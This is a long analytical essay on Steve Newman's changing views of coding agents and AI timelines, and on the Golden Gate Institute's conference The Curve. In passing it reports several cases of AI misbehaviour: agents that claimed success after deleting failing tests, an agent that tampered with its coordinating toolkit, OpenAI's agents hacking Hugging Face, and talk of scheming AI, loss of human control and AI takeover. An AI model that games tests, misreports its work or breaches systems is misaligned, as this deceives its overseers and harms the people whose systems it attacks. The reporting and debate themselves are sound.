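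The gains compound when people use the tools to improve the tools. Jesse Vincent, an entrepreneur, wrote his working habits into a system called Superpowers. It makes Claude ask questions, propose a design, write a plan and check its work against the plan every few steps. To add a new skill, the system invents a task that should need the skill, confirms that an agent fails the task without it, installs it, and checks that the agent now succeeds. Microsoft engineers were building a similar toolkit, Amplifier, under Sam Schillace, who had co-founded Google Docs with Newman. One of the engineers, Paul Payne, thought AI would take over the skills of his programming career within months.

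Newman wrote that his confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken", and he still thought full automation of software engineering was years away. As far as he knew, all these teams were working on small, new projects, whereas most programmers maintain large, old ones. The teams had chosen work that suited their tools, and they might have been exceptional anyway. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He also expected agents to go astray on complex, novel problems, because an agent told to review its own work may still miss an error of judgement. People working this way called it exhausting, since any routine they settled into was the next thing to automate.

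If the practice was going to spread, Newman expected to see many more such teams, ready-made toolkits replacing home-made ones, use on large projects and outside software, and above all adoption inside the leading AI companies. Several of these signs have appeared:

- **More teams.** Posting as simonw in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison described a team that started in July 2025 with a rule against writing any code by hand. By January 2026, significant numbers of experienced developers were starting to adopt the same rule. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* includes an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that Claude Code was the author of 4% of public changes to code on the hosting site GitHub.
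- **Ready-made toolkits.** These have proved fragile. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, whose Gas Town system coordinated groups of agents. It worked well until Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which kept finding "just two more things" to do and wanted to fiddle with Gas Town itself rather than start the real work.
- **Larger projects.** Amazon's cloud division used a swarm of agents to write a program that imitates many of its services for testing. Willison (2026) counts 29,684 sets of changes in the first three weeks. This is a big project but also a new one, so it only partly answers Newman's doubt.
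- **Use inside AI companies.** An account from Anthropic that Willison quotes describes getting Claude to run on AMD's chips. Bringing in a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. Anthropic's model Mythos did it in three days with almost no human help.

The AMD work most seriously challenges Newman's reasons for expecting limits, because the job was large and was part of an existing system. But it may have suited agents unusually well, since Claude already ran on other chips and Mythos would have had working versions to compare its results with.

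### Eight factors

By February 2026 Newman was using coding agents so much that he had trouble finding time to write about them. He had stopped programming in early 2023 but was now building personal software on evenings and weekends without reading the code. In one weekend he did most of the work of connecting an application to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and other services. In *45 Thoughts About Agents*, he attributed this new habit to a phase change in late 2025, probably triggered by Anthropic's Opus 4.5. People with no technical training could now build serious applications with coding agents, which had previously needed expert handling.

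The agents still made strange mistakes. When Newman told one that part of a web page looked wrong in dark mode, it tried to disable dark mode for the page. Other agents reported success after deleting tests that their code had failed. He found it best to have a second agent check the first one's work, or to write very detailed instructions. One prompt took him half an hour to write and saved at least a day of programming. He thought agents weren't yet ready to deal with scammers or tough negotiators, or to edit a document while someone else was editing it. He also thought that giving them proper memory might be as large a project as developing LLMs had been. He had written something similar about memory in 2023.

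He still expected very rapid change, because he now saw AI's impact as the product of eight factors. Four belong to the AI systems: initial training on text (pre-training), further training (post-training), the computing power used when a model answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent. The other four are the design of applications, users' skill, the reorganisation of work, and adoption. If each factor improved by 25%, the total impact would grow almost sixfold (1.25⁸).

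This calculation is very different from Amdahl's Law, which Newman had used a year earlier to explain why gains might stay small. When factors are multiplied, improving any one of them raises the total in proportion, even if the others don't change. A sixfold gain would become about 4.8-fold if adoption didn't grow at all. Multiplying also treats the factors as separate, although some of them replace one another. Newman observed that clever prompting techniques pass from users into agents and then into models. Users then need less skill, and counting the same improvement twice would exaggerate the gain.

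He was much less certain when the impact would show up in economic growth or health care. The AI critic Ed Zitron had complained that all this activity was achieving little, and Newman wasn't sure Zitron was wrong. Many people, Newman included, were using coding agents mostly to get better at using coding agents. He also quoted Tom Cunningham on "cadillac tasks", which would take a person a long time but have little extra value. Computing power was another limit. If 100 million office workers used agents as heavily as Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allows, they would pay $240 billion a year, and Newman thought it would take years to make enough chips for them.

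### Five years and three questions

Newman had expected AGI to take decades, but in April 2026 he told Nathan Labenz, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, that his scepticism was getting "a little harder to maintain". He still believed that AI with the full range of human abilities was "quite a ways" off, but thought that might now mean only five years.

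Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, which was finding large numbers of security flaws and could write working attacks for many of them. Newman, who hadn't used Mythos, gave it 300 points for this on a scale where full human ability would be around 50,000. He was using the numbers only to express an intuition, which he had trouble supporting with examples. The one he offered, which he called silly, was that AI couldn't take his place in a dinner conversation with his wife. He worried that he might be wrong, since he was struggling to find better examples.

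Newman was more precise about software. After SentinelOne bought his company, his team replaced the data engine beneath SentinelOne's main product while customers were using it. He would not yet let AI write such an engine unchecked, though he wondered whether he might in "a year or two." He would happily use agents to investigate how the old system worked, because a mistake in a report can't bring down a live service.

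Newman then raised three questions that made him doubt a rapid takeoff. The first was what it takes to improve an AI model. The work includes programming, but also designing the practice tasks on which models train, and he didn't know how much better someone with years of experience would be than a beginner at the judgement this requires. The second was whether an AI that became superhuman at programming and mathematics would soon be as good at marketing, teaching or managing a team. The third was whether robotics would take decades more or a superintelligent AI would quickly solve it.

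Evidence on the first question has come from the AI companies. Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" over a quarter of its research and development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026), an edition of the newsletter *Transformer*. Two months later, the three wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that a report of dramatic acceleration at Anthropic had raised fears that AI could train a more powerful successor on its own, perhaps as early as the following summer. They called the evidence OpenAI published that week, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, similar but less alarming. Even if AI leads a quarter of the work, the rest could still depend on the experienced judgement Newman asked about.

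His other two questions are further from an answer, because progress in AI research isn't progress in teaching or plumbing. Driverless cars do show how his view of physical work has changed. In 2023 they were his main example of a technology that kept taking longer than expected. By April 2026 he said that Waymo had arrived and that he preferred it to driving himself. He still saw driverless cars as a warning about robotics, because they had taken decades to develop, they didn't yet carry the public in snow, and a car is simple to control. It can only speed up, slow down and turn, and it can pull over when it can't handle a situation.

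In October 2026 Newman opened his institute's annual conference by saying it was "becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments", as Pariser reported in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. By then others were discussing periods much shorter than five years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI capable of all remote work, might or might not arrive within a year. Superintelligent AI researchers could arrive that soon without proving Newman wrong, because his five years applied to the full range of human abilities. Their arrival would help answer his second and third questions, since they might master other human abilities quickly or might still need years of practice in the world.

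## The Golden Gate Institute, The Curve and the newsletter's readers, 2024–2026

Newman's personal blog, *Am I Stronger Yet?*, became a think tank's publication because of The Curve, a conference that Rachel Weinberg founded and ran in November 2024. About 220 people from AI companies, Washington think tanks, start-ups, safety groups and universities met there to discuss where AI was going. Dean Ball, who had argued against California's SB 1047, took part in a debate on liability for AI models. Newman took the event as evidence that people who disagreed about AI seldom talked to one another, and that simply putting them in a room together would help a great deal.

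In spring 2025 Newman and Weinberg founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit, with Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a social-impact venture fund and built a business advising nonprofits on AI. The post announcing the institute also explained the newsletter's new name, Second Thoughts, which refers to Newman's practice of leaving first reactions to others. The name also suited a publication with more than one author, since Newman promised posts from both partners. He has remained the main writer, while Weinberg took charge of events. By 2026 The Curve had its own director.

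The Golden Gate Institute for AI works on four subjects: how fast AI will advance, what it will do to the economy, how democratic institutions must adapt to it, and how to bring about its benefits. Catastrophic risk is not listed by name, although it took up much of the 2026 conference.

### From meetings to essays

The institute holds meetings and publishes writing, and each is supposed to inform the other. The founders pick a question, gather people who know about it, and prepare enough to steer the discussion toward a goal. They then publish what came out of it whenever they can. Newman's example in the announcement was a post on the range of human activities that AI was not yet much good at. The method suits this subject because much of what makes a job hard has never been written down, as Newman argued in *Lab vs. Life*, so asking people who do the work may reveal obstacles that a literature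 search would miss. But the results depend heavily on who is invited, and readers of the finished essay see the organisers' synthesis rather than the discussion behind it.

Other essays began with published work. In the announcement, Newman promised a post comparing *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the Epoch AI interview. He instead wrote separate essays on the first two, and The Curve then brought their authors together.

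### Who pays

Newman named no funders when he announced the institute. More is known about the conference's sources of money. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, co-hosted the 2025 edition. Tickets for 2026 cost individuals $450 to $1,200, depending on how early they paid, institutions up to $2,000, and supporters up to $6,000, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*. The institute offered discounts and occasional help with travel to people who couldn't afford the full price.

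For a conference of about 250 people, the Golden Gate Institute for AI offered sponsors one package at $80,000, three at $40,000, four at $20,000 and an unlimited number at $8,000. Selling the eight larger packages would raise $280,000, while 250 tickets at the regular individual price for 2026, $600, would raise $150,000. These totals are based on asking prices rather than actual income, but they suggest that sponsorship could matter more to the conference than tickets. Each of the eight larger packages also included a session on the programme, and the $80,000 package included a prime-time slot on the main stage.

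### The Curve in 2025

The second edition took place on 3–5 October 2025 at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley, California. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) had announced places for 250 people, but about 350 came. The organisers encouraged attendees to skip sessions and talk to one another instead, and many speakers held office hours after their talks. Some sessions were under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what they heard but not who said it.

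The fullest account is Eli Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve*. Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble* and co-directs a nonprofit that designs online communities, attended as something of an outsider. He found that people broadly agreed AI progress would keep accelerating but disagreed a lot about how quickly. A senior official said that AI now wrote 90% of the code at one leading lab. Another attendee told him this was misleading, because the labs know better than anyone how to fit a model to their own needs and so underestimate how hard it will be for everyone else.

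Kokotajlo, who expected fast AI progress, and Kapoor, who expected slower progress, spent three hours on what their camps had in common. They agreed that the length of coding tasks AI could complete alone might quadruple within a year, and that AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. Both thought there was a wide gap between progress in the lab and use in the world. They still disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off if it ever came. The revenue figure now looks too low, given how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were growing by July 2026.

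Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that AI's abilities might stay "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem equally hard. In her view, some work is difficult to check, and some depends on context that nobody can easily type into a chatbot. Working against an opponent is a different kind of problem, and some tasks that look purely mental, such as choosing a venue for an event, need a body. Newman had been making similar points for two years.

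The most crowded session was Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Joe Allen, a writer allied with the political strategist Steve Bannon. Allen opposes AI from a somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view. In another session, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris debated whether intelligence alone would let an AI take over the world. Lee thought the world was too chaotic for that, and that other AIs, perhaps slightly less clever, would be watching for the attempt.

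Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the closing talk, on his fear of scheming AI that improves itself. The first questioner asked why he was building it, then. Clark replied that a company at the frontier could find the dangers and make them public, which would push governments to regulate. Pariser thought Clark was sincere but the plan was wild. He compared it to founding Shell to be open about the harms of oil, and doubted that investors who had put in $100 billion would let the mission come first.

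### The Curve in 2026

A few hundred people came to the third edition, on 2–4 October 2026. In 2025, the general sense had been that recursive self-improvement was at least a few years off. By the 2026 event, most of the people Pariser spoke to thought the cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. One panel opened with a scenario for 2027 in which agents write most of the code early in the year, run most of the experiments by the middle, and set the research agenda by the end. In the scenario, humans lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over, because the human reviewers stop saying no.

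Toner's talk had changed too. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that can work alone for long periods and keep learning, and thought it might take five to ten years without any extraordinary breakthrough. Its abilities could still be jagged, and AI might still find it hard to braid a child's hair, but she wondered whether such gaps would matter.

The mood was darker partly because OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The head of one lab said the incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control. A friend of Pariser's at a major lab heard a rival's alignment plan and told him it was basically the same as their own lab's. Every lab had a plan for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one for after that.

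The journalist Casey Newton thought the most striking idea of the weekend was a limit on how intelligent AI may become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that several speakers had raised it, though with few details. Such a limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI, depending on how far labs took it. Newton noted that no single lab or country could impose one, that the means of enforcing it don't exist yet, and that the US government opposes such restrictions. The Chatham House Rule prevented him from identifying the speakers, so readers can't tell whether they were executives describing what their companies might accept or campaigners repeating a long-standing demand.

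Newton guessed that a more public discussion might follow soon, and it did. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Curve gave attendees an early look at the idea, but it need not have started there. Amodei had already called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and more than 1,300 people at the top labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

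### What attendance changed

The best-documented result of the first conference is the institute itself, which Newman and his partners founded partly because of it. Most of the other evidence of the conference's effects comes from attendees' reports about themselves. After the 2024 edition, Nathan Young published a list of things he had changed his mind about after talking to people he wouldn't normally meet. Dave Kasten, a policy consultant, said only that he now understood in much more detail how Clark, Kokotajlo and Ball each saw things, which is closer to what the institute set out to do than changing people's minds.

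In 2025, Pariser said he had come to think that researchers concentrated too much on making each AI model behave well, when the near future would contain billions of them bargaining, cooperating and fighting. A society relies on teachers, police and markets as well as on people's good behavior, and he thought AI agents would need some equivalent. He admitted that he was applying his usual way of seeing things to a new field. A year later, swarms of agents were among the new worries at the conference.

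The organisers asked a few of the 350 people who came in 2025 for their impressions and published them in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. Replies that the host requests and selects are bound to be favourable, but some of them are specific:

- Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard dozens of suggestions on student privacy and AI safety that her union had not considered, and hoped to work them into its training for members.
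- Clark noticed that AI safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears about AI's effect on society, and thought they could form a coalition.
- Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that people on the left and right shared her worry about how much a personal AI assistant will know about its user. She asked whether the shared concern could lead to shared action.

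Weingarten's is the most useful of these because anyone can check it later. If ideas she heard at The Curve appear in the union's training materials, the conference will have affected what teachers learn about AI.

*A Coalition For The Future*, a guest post in the newsletter by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described a bargain that people discussed privately throughout The Curve in 2025. Safety advocates would get federal rules for the most powerful models, and their opponents would get a federal law overriding the state AI laws they disliked. Leicht met few people there who would have turned the deal down. But many of them had been on opposite sides over SB 1047, so they deeply distrusted each other, and each camp suspected the other of planning to cheat.

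Within weeks, both sides had seen their fears confirmed, one by a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and the other by angry posts about Anthropic and a newer California law, SB 53. But Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote a measured post about his disagreements with the safety movement. Among other things, he asked for more conversations between people who expect fast progress and sceptics like Kapoor, of the kind The Curve had just arranged. The Golden Gate Institute for AI later listed Krishnan among the speakers for 2026.

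The joint article by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps also came out in November 2025, a month after Kokotajlo and Kapoor's session. It covers the same subject, so it is the most likely case of a Curve discussion leading to published work. But the dates would also fit if the two teams had already been planning the article and used the session to try it out.

It is even harder to separate the effect of a conference from that of outside events. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Toner's emphasis shifted and the attendees' timelines shortened, but Newman's timelines also shortened, which he attributes largely to using coding agents.

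### Who is in the room

The Curve's organisers choose its guests and sell sessions to sponsors, so attendees could easily mistake their own consensus for the state of expert opinion. Guests are formally selected for expecting AI to be transformative, but within that limit the range is wide. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* page lists Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of LLMs, alongside Kokotajlo, Weingarten, Allen, the short-story writer Ted Chiang and executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2026 speakers included the heads of a large trade union and a parents' campaign group, the head of AI policy at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and Tyler Cowen, whose forecast for AI's effect on growth was among the lowest that Newman had cited.

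These people disagree about policy, values and speed, but less about how much AI will matter. At the 2025 conference, attendees could stick pins in a chart to show how important they expected AI to be, and most put it on a par with the rise of the human species. The only pin as low as electricity and the internet was a sample, placed by the person setting up the board to show that such an answer was allowed. Kapoor, who was at the conference, roughly compares AI to those technologies, so the chart missed at least one view. But someone who thinks the whole boom is a mistake, as Ed Zitron seems to, would have trouble getting in. Newman has taken Zitron's complaints seriously in print, but he is less likely to hear them at his own event.

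The effect of sponsorship is harder to judge. Eight paid sessions are a small part of a programme with dozens of speakers, but a company can pay $80,000 to appear on the main stage, while a critic needs an invitation. AI companies also supply many of the speakers. But the institute admits journalists, posts recordings of some sessions, and published Pariser's comparison of Anthropic to an oil company in its own newsletter. In his 2025 account, he also called some of the lab staff's ideas about society "ungrounded", and the institute invited him back the next year.

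Leicht worried more about the conference's distance from everyone else than about narrowness within it. Attendees argued carefully about child safety, for instance, while politicians outside were looking for 30-second clips. He feared that the people at The Curve would split into the factions of that outside fight, or waste their remaining influence trying to beat one another.

### Readers and influence

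The newsletter gained about 1,800 readers between two posts in August 2025, the month of Newman's essays on GPT-5. Some people who subscribe to a newsletter never open it, but the gain shows that the essays could attract a new audience quickly when a major model came out. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, has also cross-posted Newman's work to its subscribers.

Some of that audience has little connection to the AI industry. Under the 2025 announcement, one reader wrote that they had worked on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, in the 1960s, and another admitted that half the time they couldn't follow what anyone was talking about. The specialists found Newman earlier. Kokotajlo debated timelines with him on LessWrong in 2023, before *AI 2027* or the institute existed. The essay Newman posted there in January 2025 started the detailed argument about how much AI could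 speed up research.

Much of the attention since then has come from people who also go to The Curve. Lee spoke there in 2025. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Newman for the Cognitive Revolution in April 2026, had praised the 2024 conference as a "good faith meeting of the minds". Of the five outside write-ups that the institute recommended in 2025, one was by Lee and another by Shakeel Hashim of *Transformer*, who became a speaker in 2026. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was also on the 2026 speaker list. Their judgement may still be right, but five favourable mentions from one circle of acquaintances are weaker evidence than five from strangers. Press coverage of the conference doesn't always mention the newsletter, and Newton's article on the 2026 edition names neither Newman nor *Second Thoughts*.

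The Curve's attendees include members of Congress, state officials and senior staff at the leading labs, which gives the organisers a chance to be heard by policymakers but does not show that they have influenced decisions. Pariser, Leicht and Newton do not trace any law or company policy to the conference, and attendees' reflections describe plans and new acquaintances rather than decisions. The bargain over federal and state law came closest to a real decision, but Leicht presented it as something that people in Washington and Berkeley were already negotiating, with The Curve as one of the places where they could talk.
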